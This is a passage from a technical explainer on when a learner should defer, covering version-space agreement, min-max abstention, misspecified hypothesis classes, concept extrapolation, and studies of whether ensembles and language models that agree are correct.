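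Any two of these hypotheses, however, disagree on only two numbers. The disputed region is huge because different pairs disagree on different numbers, but only one hypothesis can be true. Suppose the learner's fitted hypothesis labels all 10,000 test numbers "no". If the learner answers all of them, it makes at most one mistake, so its worst-case loss is 1/10,000. Deferring on all of them gives a loss of 0.1, so min-max abstention answers them all.

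Min-max abstention behaves differently if 1,000 of the 10,000 test inputs are copies of the same number. A learner that answers every copy could be wrong 1,000 times, for a loss of 0.1. Min-max abstention defers on nearly all the copies and answers the other 9,000 inputs, which reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.01.

The table compares four rules in these two cases and a third, with thresholds, where 1,000 of the 10,000 test numbers are far above the training range. We assume that two of the other 9,000 are disputed and that the fitted threshold could be wrong about both. Each deferral carries a penalty of 0.1.

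| Test set | Answer everything | Defer outside the training region | Defer on every disputed input | Min-max abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, 1,000 numbers far away | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| One-yes rules, all numbers different | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| One-yes rules, 1,000 copies of one number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.01 |

Min-max abstention achieves the low loss in the second row, but its guarantee is weaker. The strict rule, which defers on every disputed input, never makes a mistake, while min-max abstention may label as no the one number whose correct label is yes. If that mistake would be a disaster, the loss for it should be more than ten times the loss for a deferral. When the loss for a deferral is less than 1/n of the loss for a mistake, one mistake adds more loss than deferring on the whole batch of n inputs, so min-max abstention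 defers on every disputed input, as the strict rule does.

### Using the test inputs, with and without labels

Kalai and Kanade build on *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), in which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues give a method for finding suspicious groups of test inputs. They consider an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. A rule that decides where to defer before the test inputs arrive can't protect against this unless it already defers on that input. A learner that has the whole batch can notice the repetition.

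Intervals are a simple case. If the training data includes yes examples, the learner defers only in the gaps between them and the nearest no examples, and makes no mistakes. If there are only no examples, every new number is disputed. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest deferring on any stretch that contains more than k test numbers and no training numbers, and answering no everywhere else. The learner then makes at most k mistakes if the true interval contains none of the training numbers.

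Their general method, Rejectron, fits a hypothesis h and then searches for other hypotheses that agree with h on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs. It defers on any input where one of them disagrees with h. For any class with finite VC dimension d, the error rate on test inputs plus the deferral rate on new inputs from P is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Kalai and Kanade get a term of about d/n because they count deferrals only on test inputs.

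A second version, URejectron, does not use the training labels. It looks for two hypotheses that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It is therefore a kind of novelty detector that takes the hypothesis class into account. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it may reject inputs unnecessarily.

In the threshold example, thresholds of 500 and 2,000 both label the training numbers 10 and 20 as no, but they label 1,000 differently. If the batch has enough numbers between 500 and 2,000, URejectron defers on them. Rejectron doesn't, because the training label of 20 is yes, which rules out both thresholds.

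Both methods need a batch of test inputs, which isn't always available when a system has to answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a delayed check can still be useful, for example if a website reviews its image classifier's decisions once a day. Kalai and Kanade's method can handle a single new input by substituting it for one input in an earlier batch.

### Protection that only a novelty detector gives

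The guarantees for agreement and for min-max abstention both depend on realizability, which fails if, for instance, an image belongs to a class absent from training. Every hypothesis that fits the training data may then give the image the same wrong label, but a novelty detector can still flag it.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. Its training data has no examples of COVID-19, so it may label infected patients' scans normal. A detector that flagged a group of unusual scans could alert doctors to a new disease, even if it did so too late to correct the first diagnoses.

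Detectors catch many inputs of this kind. In the OpenOOD tests, the best score for separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from the easier new classes was about 96%. Detectors are much less reliable when the new classes resemble the known ones, and they can't help if the correct labels change while the inputs look the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give a change in the law on illegal images as an example of how this could happen.

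A detector also doesn't have to block an input. Zhang and colleagues note that a system could give its answer with a warning that the input is unfamiliar. If the system has to either answer or defer, deferring on an unfamiliar input with an agreed label is worthwhile when the chance that the label is wrong is greater than the deferral cost, α. If α is 0.1, that chance has to be above 10%. If a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a deferral, it only has to be above 0.1%.

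## When every remaining hypothesis is wrong

The proof that settled answers are correct depends on three conditions:

1. The true rule is in the hypothesis class.
2. Every training label matches the true rule, so the data doesn't eliminate it.
3. The rule that was true of the training inputs is also true of the new ones.

If any of these fails, the remaining hypotheses may all give an input the same wrong label. A system that defers only when they disagree then outputs that label without warning.

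### A true rule outside the class

In the threshold example, 10 is labelled no and 20 is labelled yes. Suppose the numbers are doses of a medicine in milligrams, and "yes" means that the dose helps the patient. Every threshold that fits the data labels 1,000 yes. But if doses above 100 milligrams are poisonous, the true rule is an interval, so no threshold matches it, and a patient given 1,000 milligrams on the basis of that label could die.

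A thousand more examples between 0 and 50 milligrams wouldn't reveal the problem, because some threshold would fit them all. But no threshold labels 20 milligrams yes and 500 no, so a single 500-milligram example labelled no would empty the version space and show that something was wrong. Detecting the problem this way requires data from the region where the class fails.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot's candidate objectives don't include distance from people, so it attributes the push to some other objective and changes its behaviour in ways she didn't intend. The paper proposes that the robot check whether the push would be a good way to achieve any of those objectives, and learn little from it if not. In a user study, this reduced the unintended learning.

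### Wrong labels and approximate hypotheses

Now suppose the true rule is a threshold of 50, and the patient who took 20 milligrams recovered by chance. The label for 20 eliminates every threshold above 20, including the true one. All the remaining thresholds label 30 yes, which is wrong. They also label 1,000 yes, which is right, but only because 1,000 is above the true threshold too.

The usual fix, as in the language example, is to keep hypotheses that make a few training errors. Balcan and colleagues keep every hypothesis that mislabels at most a fraction ν of the training examples, and answer only where all of these hypotheses agree. They prove that this method answers as many inputs as possible while guaranteeing that each answer matches every hypothesis kept. If the true rule is one of those hypotheses, the answers are correct.

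This repair needs some redundancy in the data. With only the examples 10 and 20 and one error allowed, every threshold qualifies and no number is settled. If the data has 8, 9 and 10 labelled no and 20, 21 and 22 labelled yes, allowing one error leaves only thresholds above 9 and up to 21, and 1,000 is a settled yes again.

Allowing errors can also hide the fact that the class contains no correct hypothesis. If the example 500 is added, correctly labelled no because the dose is poisonous, the version space is empty when no errors are allowed. With one error allowed, the thresholds above 10 and up to 20 still qualify, because each gets only 500 wrong. The learner then treats the one informative example as noise, and all the remaining thresholds still label 1,000 yes.

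*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes mistaking a wrong hypothesis class for noise as perhaps the biggest limitation of its method for detecting that a robot's hypotheses are inadequate. A wrong class, especially a flexible one, may explain a person's behaviour well enough that the mismatch looks like slight noise. More data, and more varied data, makes this less likely. Even when the method detects a mismatch, it can't show whether the robot has the wrong candidate objectives or the wrong model of how people act on their objectives.

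Sometimes no hypothesis is exactly right, but one is close everywhere. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends the KWIK framework to this case by allowing the best hypothesis to have some error. An efficient agnostic learner can still be used to model an environment and choose actions efficiently, but agnostic learning can be much slower than learning in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

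Taylor and colleagues write that even with linear hypotheses, the number of labels a person has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the number doubled with each dimension, a problem with 30 dimensions would need about a billion labels. In the standard framework, a wrong prediction eliminates a hypothesis for good. But if even the best hypothesis can be slightly off, a small error isn't enough to eliminate one, so the learner gets less information from each label.

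### A correct label that is not on the list

Suppose the numbers are temperatures of water in degrees Celsius at ordinary pressure, with −10 labelled ice and 20 labelled liquid. Every threshold that fits the training data labels 150 as liquid, but water at 150 degrees is steam.

Adding more rules that use the same two labels can't fix this. At best, the hypotheses would disagree about whether 150 is ice or liquid, and both labels are wrong. The engineer has to add the label "steam" and allow a second threshold where steam begins. The hypotheses then disagree about whether 150 is liquid or steam, so the learner defers, but they still agree that −50 is ice.

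The tank classifier has the same weakness. Suppose its tank-type rule labels a tank "US" unless it has a Soviet hull and turret. The type rule and the brightness rule would then both label a British tank photographed on a dull day "US", so the classifier would give that label without treating the image as disputed. A designer could add the label "other", but without examples of other tanks, the training data would barely constrain where that category begins. Many unfamiliar tanks would become disputed, including some that are Soviet or American.

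### A label that changes its meaning

The third condition can fail even if the learner has found the exact rule people used to label the training data. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

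In the past, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all occurred together, so any of them could serve as the definition of death. Surgery made it possible for one to occur without the others, and doctors now generally use brain death. Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where features that used to occur together no longer do and the label fits less well than it did.

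A learner defers on an unfamiliar input only if its hypotheses disagree about the label. If one hypothesis is about hearts and another is about brains, both fit the old records but disagree about a transplant patient, so the learner defers. If every hypothesis is a different way of measuring a heartbeat, they all wrongly label the patient dead, and the learner doesn't defer.

Including rules about both hearts and brains only postpones the problem. Franklin and colleagues point out that the definition of death would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Both kinds of rule would then agree that a patient with neither organ working was dead, even if a hospital could revive that patient. The old records can't show that a future treatment will make this answer wrong.

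### Inputs chosen because the hypotheses approve of them

If all three conditions hold exactly, even an adversary can't find a settled input with a wrong label, but a search can find the exceptions if any condition holds only approximately.

Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the tank classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones. They point out that guarantees that depend on similar training and test data then no longer apply. The guarantee for settled inputs doesn't depend on that similarity, but the disguise can still make it fail. The tank-type rule uses the shape of the hull and turret, which matched the tank's real nationality in every training photograph. If a Soviet tank is fitted with false panels in the shape of an American hull and turret and photographed on a dull day, both rules label it US. That label is wrong because the true rule was about which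 army the tank belonged to, and the class contained a rule about shape instead.

A system that chooses its own inputs can accidentally find ones that every hypothesis gets wrong. Suppose it searches through random designs for a machine part, and all its hypotheses approve 1% of them. One in a million of all the designs is approved but dangerous, so an approved design picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the system picks the approved design with the highest score, and the dangerous designs score highest because they exploit whatever the hypotheses leave out. A search through a million designs has about a 63% chance of ending on a dangerous one.

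Franklin and colleagues connect such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence about inputs that someone found by searching for ones that get approved.

### How the class determines answers far from the data

Most of these failures involve inputs outside the range of the training data, where the hypothesis class mostly determines the label. The table shows which labels the same two examples, 10 labelled no and 20 labelled yes, settle under four different classes.

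| Hypothesis class | Label of 5 | Label of 15 | Label of 1,000 | All settled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | No | Disputed | Yes | 10 and below, 20 and above |
| Intervals | No | Disputed | Disputed | 10 and below, and 20 itself |
| All functions | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Only 10 and 20 |
| Thresholds with every label reversed from 500 up | No | Disputed | No | 10 and below, 20 and above |

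An interval that fits the data must start above 10, so every such interval still labels 5 "no". It can end at 20 or anywhere higher, so some of these intervals label 1,000 "yes" and others label it "no". Mitchell showed that if the class contains all functions, the ones that fit the data split this way on every new number.

The reversed thresholds determine the labels of as many numbers as the ordinary ones do, but they give 1,000 the opposite label. The two classes contain the same rules for numbers below 500, so no amount of data from that range could show which class is right. A learner using either class would find that all its remaining hypotheses agree about 1,000.

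Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, point out that ordinary assumptions such as smoothness are enough to estimate a function with numerical outputs within the range of the data. Estimating it outside that range requires an assumption about how the function continues. They sort these assumptions into three groups. The first fixes the function's form, for example as a straight line. The second gives it a property that holds everywhere, such as always rising or repeating at regular intervals. The third relies on a known mechanism, such as a law of physics.

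Their own assumption is that a function is never more extreme outside the data than inside it. In the simplest version, its slope stays between the lowest and highest slopes in the observed range. Suppose a medicine's benefit rises by between 1 and 2 points per milligram in the tested range and reaches 5 points at 20 milligrams. Under this assumption, the benefit must be between 15 and 25 points at 30 milligrams, and between 985 and 1,965 points at 1,000 milligrams.

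The range of possible benefits gets wider with distance from the data, but it stays above zero, so "helps" is a settled label even at 1,000 milligrams. If the slope had varied between −1 and 2 in the tested range, the label would be settled only up to 25 milligrams. Both calculations are valid, but they rely on the assumption about slopes, which is false for any medicine that helps more and more up to some dose and then becomes poisonous.

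### Testing an agreement by widening the class

An engineer can't usually prove that the true rule is in the class, but can check how much an answer depends on it. The test is to widen the class in ways that an informed sceptic would find plausible, and see whether the hypotheses still agree:

1. List changes that the sceptic might suggest. These could include an upper limit, an extra label, a few errors in the training data, or a feature that never varied in training.
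2. Add the corresponding hypotheses to the class.
3. Run the opposite-label test on the input again.
4. If the input is now disputed, defer or look for an example that would settle it. If not, the answer has survived that change.

As in the language example, adding hypotheses can shrink the agreement region but never enlarge it. An input that all the hypotheses still agree on keeps its label, and that label is now guaranteed to be correct under a weaker assumption, that the true rule is somewhere in the wider class. In the medicine example, after the change from thresholds to intervals, the hypotheses still agree on "no" for 5 milligrams but no longer agree on "yes" for 1,000.

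When the class had one rule for tank type and one for brightness, both labelled the white-painted Soviet tank in bright snow as Soviet, so its label was settled. Suppose a sceptic adds a rule that looks only at the hull and another that looks only at the turret. Both parts are Soviet, so the label is still settled. But if the sceptic also adds the green-vehicle rule from the original tank example, "Soviet if the tank is green and the light is bright, otherwise US", the rules no longer agree, because this one labels the white tank as US.

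One label can restore the disagreement. If a person labels a green US tank in sunshine, the brightness rule and the new rule both get it wrong and are eliminated. The sceptic can then propose "Soviet if it has a Soviet hull and turret and is green, otherwise US". This rule fits the new label, and the remaining hypotheses disagree about the white tank again. Only a labelled photograph of a Soviet tank in another colour can rule it out, because every Soviet tank in the data so far is green.

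The sceptic could keep adding exceptions like this until the class contained every function, and then the hypotheses that fit the training data would disagree on every input outside it. The test therefore depends on which additions are plausible.

In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2024) describe a way to report how far the set of hypotheses can be widened before one that fits the data disagrees with the learner's answer. Each hypothesis gets a complexity score. For numbers on a line, the score can be how many times the label changes from left to right, so a threshold scores 1 and an interval normally scores 2. The learner finds the simplest hypothesis that fits the data and answers with its label for the new input. It also reports the score of the simplest hypothesis that fits the data but labels the input differently. The answer is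 correct if the true rule has a lower score than this second hypothesis.

Suppose 5 and 10 are labelled no, and 20 and 30 are labelled yes. One threshold fits them, with a score of 1:

| New number | Label from the simplest rule | Label changes needed for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 3 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 2 |
| 15 | Either | 1 |

A rule needs three switches to label 25 no: to yes before 20, back to no before 25, and to yes again before 30. It needs only two to label 1,000 no, and the data already requires one of them. If the class is widened to allow two switches, the rules that fit the data therefore still agree on 25 but not on 1,000. Rules with one switch already disagree on 15, so the learner abstains there.

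The method can also allow for a limited number of corrupted training examples. Blum and Saless prove that, for any limits on complexity and corruption, no learner with this kind of guarantee can certify more inputs than this method. A user still has to decide how complex the true rule might be, but can decide after seeing how complex the rival is.

### Deciding which hypotheses to leave out

Blum and Saless's method uses simplicity to decide which rules to consider. One argument for this is that a rule with an arbitrary exception usually takes longer to describe than the same rule without it. But simplicity is a poor way to choose a single rule, because the simplest one may be wrong. A rule based on brightness, for example, is much simpler than one based on tank type. Franklin and colleagues also mention a successful classifier for collapsed lungs that turned out to detect chest drains, which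 doctors use to treat the condition, so it was useless for finding patients who still needed treatment. Keeping every rule up to some level of complexity is safer, provided that the level is high enough to include the true rule.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends a different use of simplicity. It argues that a learner should keep its hypothesis class simple because certain guarantees require it, such as the guarantee that a rule's error rate on the training data will be close to its true error rate. A simple class here is one with a small capacity as a whole, which the VC dimension measures. A class of only a few hypotheses has a small capacity even if those hypotheses are very complicated.

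This argument doesn't justify trusting agreement far from the data. The ordinary thresholds and the ones that reverse at 500 have the same capacity, but the hypotheses that fit the data in one class all give 1,000 the opposite label from those in the other. To prefer the ordinary thresholds, a learner needs some reason to think that labels don't reverse at 500.

Prior probabilities can express such reasons without excluding any rule. Suppose an engineer gives the tank-type rule a prior probability of 60%, the brightness rule 39% and the green-vehicle rule 1%. All three fit the training photographs perfectly, so the data leaves these probabilities unchanged. The rules disagree about the white Soviet tank, but the probability of "Soviet" is 99%. By the earlier comparison of deferrals and mistakes, the system should answer if a deferral is a tenth as bad as a mistake, and defer if it is a thousandth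 as bad.

The class can then contain every conceivable exception, as long as the exceptions together have little weight. But the answer is only as good as the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian classifier could become suitably unsure about the tanks if it had a variable for how much the light level matters. In practice, it is hard to include the right variables. A rule that the engineer never thought of has a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

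Knowledge of causes can rule out some hypotheses more firmly. Repainting a tank doesn't change which army owns it, so an engineer who knows this can reject the green-vehicle rule even though it fits every photograph. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using the result to calculate the energy needed for a rocket launch, which works because physicists understand the mechanism. They contrast this with using a drug trial on adults to predict the effect on infants, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism.

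Causal knowledge may still leave the shape of a relationship open. A doctor may be certain that the medicine causes the recovery and still not know what 1,000 milligrams would do. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) studies interventions that push a cause beyond its observed range, where two causal models that match all the observed data can still predict different effects. The paper rules this out by assuming that any two candidate functions that are equal throughout the observed range are equal everywhere. The class of straight lines meets this condition if the data covers at least two values of the cause, but the class of all smooth curves doesn't.

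### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's coauthors, treats this as a problem of concept extrapolation, meaning how a concept should extend to a new setting. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, places the cases on a continuum. They range from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic picture of the world, such as the move from Newton's physics to relativity. The white Soviet tank belongs near the repainted car.

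Some concepts can be extended in more than one reasonable way. Armstrong's example is temperature, which began with the feeling that a day was hot or cold. One modern extension is a quantity in physics, defined by how energy changes with entropy. Another is the study of how people experience heat. The old examples can't determine which extension is correct, because the answer for a new case may depend on what people want the concept for. A person who receives such a case from a deferring system may have to make a decision, not just report a fact.

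Armstrong wants a system to produce several candidate extensions when features that occurred together in training no longer do. In one example, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system is later shown unsmiling people with "happy" written on them. It should then consider both a rule about faces and a rule about text.

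However, there are many more than two possible rules. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled images can show which of these distinctions matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, separating the top digit from the bottom one is useful. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter.

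To choose what to add in the widening test, the engineer can therefore look for features that appeared together in the training data but appear separately in unlabelled data from the new setting. If the new photographs include Soviet tanks on dull days, for example, the class should have separate rules for tank type and brightness.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the problem of arbitrary reversals. Past evidence that someone wants a high bank balance is also consistent with their wanting a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. New features of this kind appear all the time, so there is always another way to reverse a concept. Armstrong replies that he would ignore such reversals unless there is some evidence for them, because a person who planned to change their mind at that point would probably have said or done something that showed it.

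Armstrong compares these cases to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and was first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not first examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but nobody expects the first emerald examined afterwards to be blue.

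The same policy treats the two reversals in the medicine example differently if it also uses evidence from outside the training set. Nothing suggests that every label switches at exactly 500 milligrams, so a learner can leave that rule out. But any doctor could tell an engineer that many other medicines are poisonous in large doses, and this is a good reason to include intervals rather than use only thresholds.

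Armstrong admits that these decisions depend on human judgments about which changes are relevant. When several extensions of a value remain, he suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that an outcome has to do reasonably well on each. This is a placeholder for a fuller method, and it doesn't really work if one extension values exactly what another opposes. Armstrong also says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he thinks experiments are the main way to find out how well it works.

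## Does agreement among trained models predict correctness?

For simple hypothesis classes, a learner can prove that every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same answer for an input. With large neural networks, an engineer usually has an ensemble of perhaps five trained models and can only check whether those five agree. No proof guarantees that the answer they agree on is correct, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The results are mixed, partly because many experiments tested whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs rather than whether agreed answers are correct.

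### Why an ensemble is a narrow sample

Researchers usually build an ensemble by training one type of network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks all fit the data, but they are far from an even sample of all the networks that could fit it. A gap or error in the training data affects all of them. Their shared architecture makes some rules easier to represent than others, and they tend to learn whichever useful feature is easiest. In the tank story, five networks trained this way could all learn brightness and agree that a US tank in a sunny field is Soviet. The two waterbird networks that seemed to rely on the background may be a real example.

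*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) compares the spread of an ensemble's predictions with Bayesian uncertainty, which in principle covers every function that could have produced the data, weighted by its plausibility. For a simplified kind of network with more parameters than it needs to fit the data, the two match under a convenient assumption about the network's features, but can differ a lot without it. A small spread among trained networks is therefore weak evidence that few other answers fit the data.

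### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar images

Around 2022, many researchers expected ensemble members to disagree more on inputs further from the training data, where the examples constrain them less. Threshold classifiers are an exception, since all those that fit the examples 10 and 20 agree on 1,000. Two 2022 studies of image classifiers found that disagreement adds little information about unfamiliar inputs beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty.

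Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of a standard image network on 200 ImageNet classes. They measured disagreement using entropy, which is how spread out a set of probabilities is. Disagreement was the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The table shows this calculation for two networks and two labels, A and B.

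| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of A | Certain of A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Certain of A | Certain of B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% each | 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The unfamiliar images came from nine collections, which included photographs of other objects, medical images and random noise. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the disagreement score also accepted 79% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the collections. The entropy of a single network's prediction did better, accepting 62%. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the disagreement score accepted 90% and the single network's entropy accepted 59%. Averaging the ensemble members' energy scores instead lowered the overall figure for unfamiliar images to 43%.

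Xia and Bouganis's explanation corresponds to the last row of the table. All five networks were unsure about many of the unfamiliar images, and networks that spread their probability over many labels can't disagree much. Disagreement worked best on a collection of images that researchers had chosen because a network labelled them confidently.

Low disagreement on an unfamiliar image can therefore mean that the networks are all unsure, which gives a system no answer to act on. If they are all confident, the training data may determine the label, or the networks may all be making the same mistake. This experiment couldn't show how often an agreed label is correct, because every unfamiliar image belonged to a class outside the 200 the networks could choose from, so any label they gave was wrong.

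*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using newly collected photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted images. Neither change alters the correct labels. The ensemble members disagreed more on these images than on ordinary test images. But among images with the same average uncertainty across the individual networks, disagreement was nearly the same whether or not the images came from a changed source. Disagreement therefore adds little information about the change once that average is known. Low disagreement on changed images isn't necessarily a failure, though, since every hypothesis that fits the training data may agree on their labels.

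Later work found that disagreement depends on the size of the models. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and compared the averages on photographs of house numbers. The averages of larger groups differed less. Wider single networks trained on handwritten digits also disagreed less, although their accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, and recovered some of the hidden disagreement by splitting large models into parts. Five large networks may therefore agree on an input even if five small networks with about the same accuracy would disagree.

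Stronger networks also tend to disagree less. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a follow-up study of nearly 600 ensembles, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) rewarded networks for giving different predictions on the training data. This improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, and the reward disturbs those predictions most. (DivDis and D-BAT instead train networks to disagree on separate, unlabelled inputs.) The best ensembles consisted of powerful networks that disagreed little, so an engineer who chooses an ensemble for its accuracy may get one whose networks rarely disagree enough to signal doubt.

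More training data has a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, on top of a fixed network, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of classifiers compatible with the data. As the number of examples grew, that range shrank and the classifier's uncertainty became less useful for spotting other kinds of object. This is a defect in a novelty detector, but a system that defers when the classifiers disagree should behave this way, unless the correct label is not one of its options.

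### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though different companies train them with different designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

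Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described a link between them. Polling models from several companies may therefore give fewer independent answers than it appears to.

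Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when models make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, both are right on 81% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 6% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer for 86% of questions and on a wrong one for 3.6%. An answer they agree on is now wrong 4% of the time, ten times as often as with independent errors, but it is still more reliable than either model alone, which is wrong 10% of the time.

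Asking one model the same question repeatedly tests even less of the version space. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across the models and benchmarks.

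Some of this consistency had nothing to do with the content of the answers. The two models Ding checked chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected if they chose all four options equally often. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the accuracy of a smaller model's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate. A bias like this can make a model repeat a wrong answer, and can make two models that share the bias agree on one.

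Ding also compared gpt-4.1 with each of three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of the questions. When both models in a pair missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases. These samples are small, and the answer key may be wrong on a few questions, so some of the shared answers counted as wrong could be correct.

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests whether language models keep the same answer when someone rewords a question or reorders its options without changing its meaning. Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong that consistent ones had. But when a model was consistent overall and still wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants in 78% of cases. A majority vote over the variants can't correct those errors.

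*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which covers only pairs of models that were both wrong. Still, errors shared this often limit what voting can achieve. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't reliably identify which one.

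The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it could be a sensible choice for someone without the labelled questions needed to find the best one. Unlike voting, deferring on disagreement requires an answer only when the models agree. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A system that answered only when they were unanimous would have answered between 95 and 100 questions, with at least 95% of those answers right, and deferred on about two-thirds of the test. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document missing from the prompt and others had ambiguous or contested answers.

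### Agreement at new hospitals

The language tests used hard questions, but not ones chosen to be unlike the models' training data. Medical studies come closer to testing unfamiliar inputs, since a model often has to work on patients or equipment from a hospital it wasn't trained on.

In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) studied a network that outlines polyps, small growths in the bowel, in colonoscopy images. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on 1,223 images from four others. A second network outlined the same images. They measured agreement as the overlap between the two outlines, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and ranges from 0 to 1. They counted an outline as a failure if its overlap with an expert's outline was below 0.5.

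Agreement predicted success well. The AUROC for detecting failures was 92% with a retrained copy of the first network as the referee, and 96% with a different architecture. With the retrained copy, keeping only the half of the images with the most agreement raised the average overlap with the experts' outlines from 0.73 to 0.91. The referee had to be independent to be useful. A large medical model that started from the first network's own outline reached an AUROC of only 86%, despite its very different design.

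Part of this success depends on how Gupta and Singla scored blank outlines. In 130 images that contained a polyp, both the first network and its retrained copy found none. The networks agreed, but the scoring rule counted two blank outlines as zero agreement and so flagged all 130 images as likely failures. These images account for 55% of the first network's 236 failures. A system that accepted two blank outlines as an agreed "no polyp" would have missed all of them. But many images in a clinic contain no polyp, so a system used there couldn't treat every blank outline as a failure.

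The blank outlines also show how much the architecture matters. The first network left 177 of the 1,223 images blank, and its retrained copy left 130 of those (73%) blank as well. The network with a different architecture marked something in all 177, but Gupta and Singla had already removed 25 images that it and the first network both left blank. With those included, it left 25 of 202 (12%) blank. Its marks weren't always correct, but they revealed disagreement where the retrained copy usually agreed with the first network.

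When Gupta and Singla left out images with blank outlines, the AUROC fell to 88% with the different architecture and 78% with the retrained copy. Here too, the networks shared some errors. In one example, the two networks' outlines had an overlap score of 0.79 with each other, but the first network's outline scored only 0.47 against the expert's.

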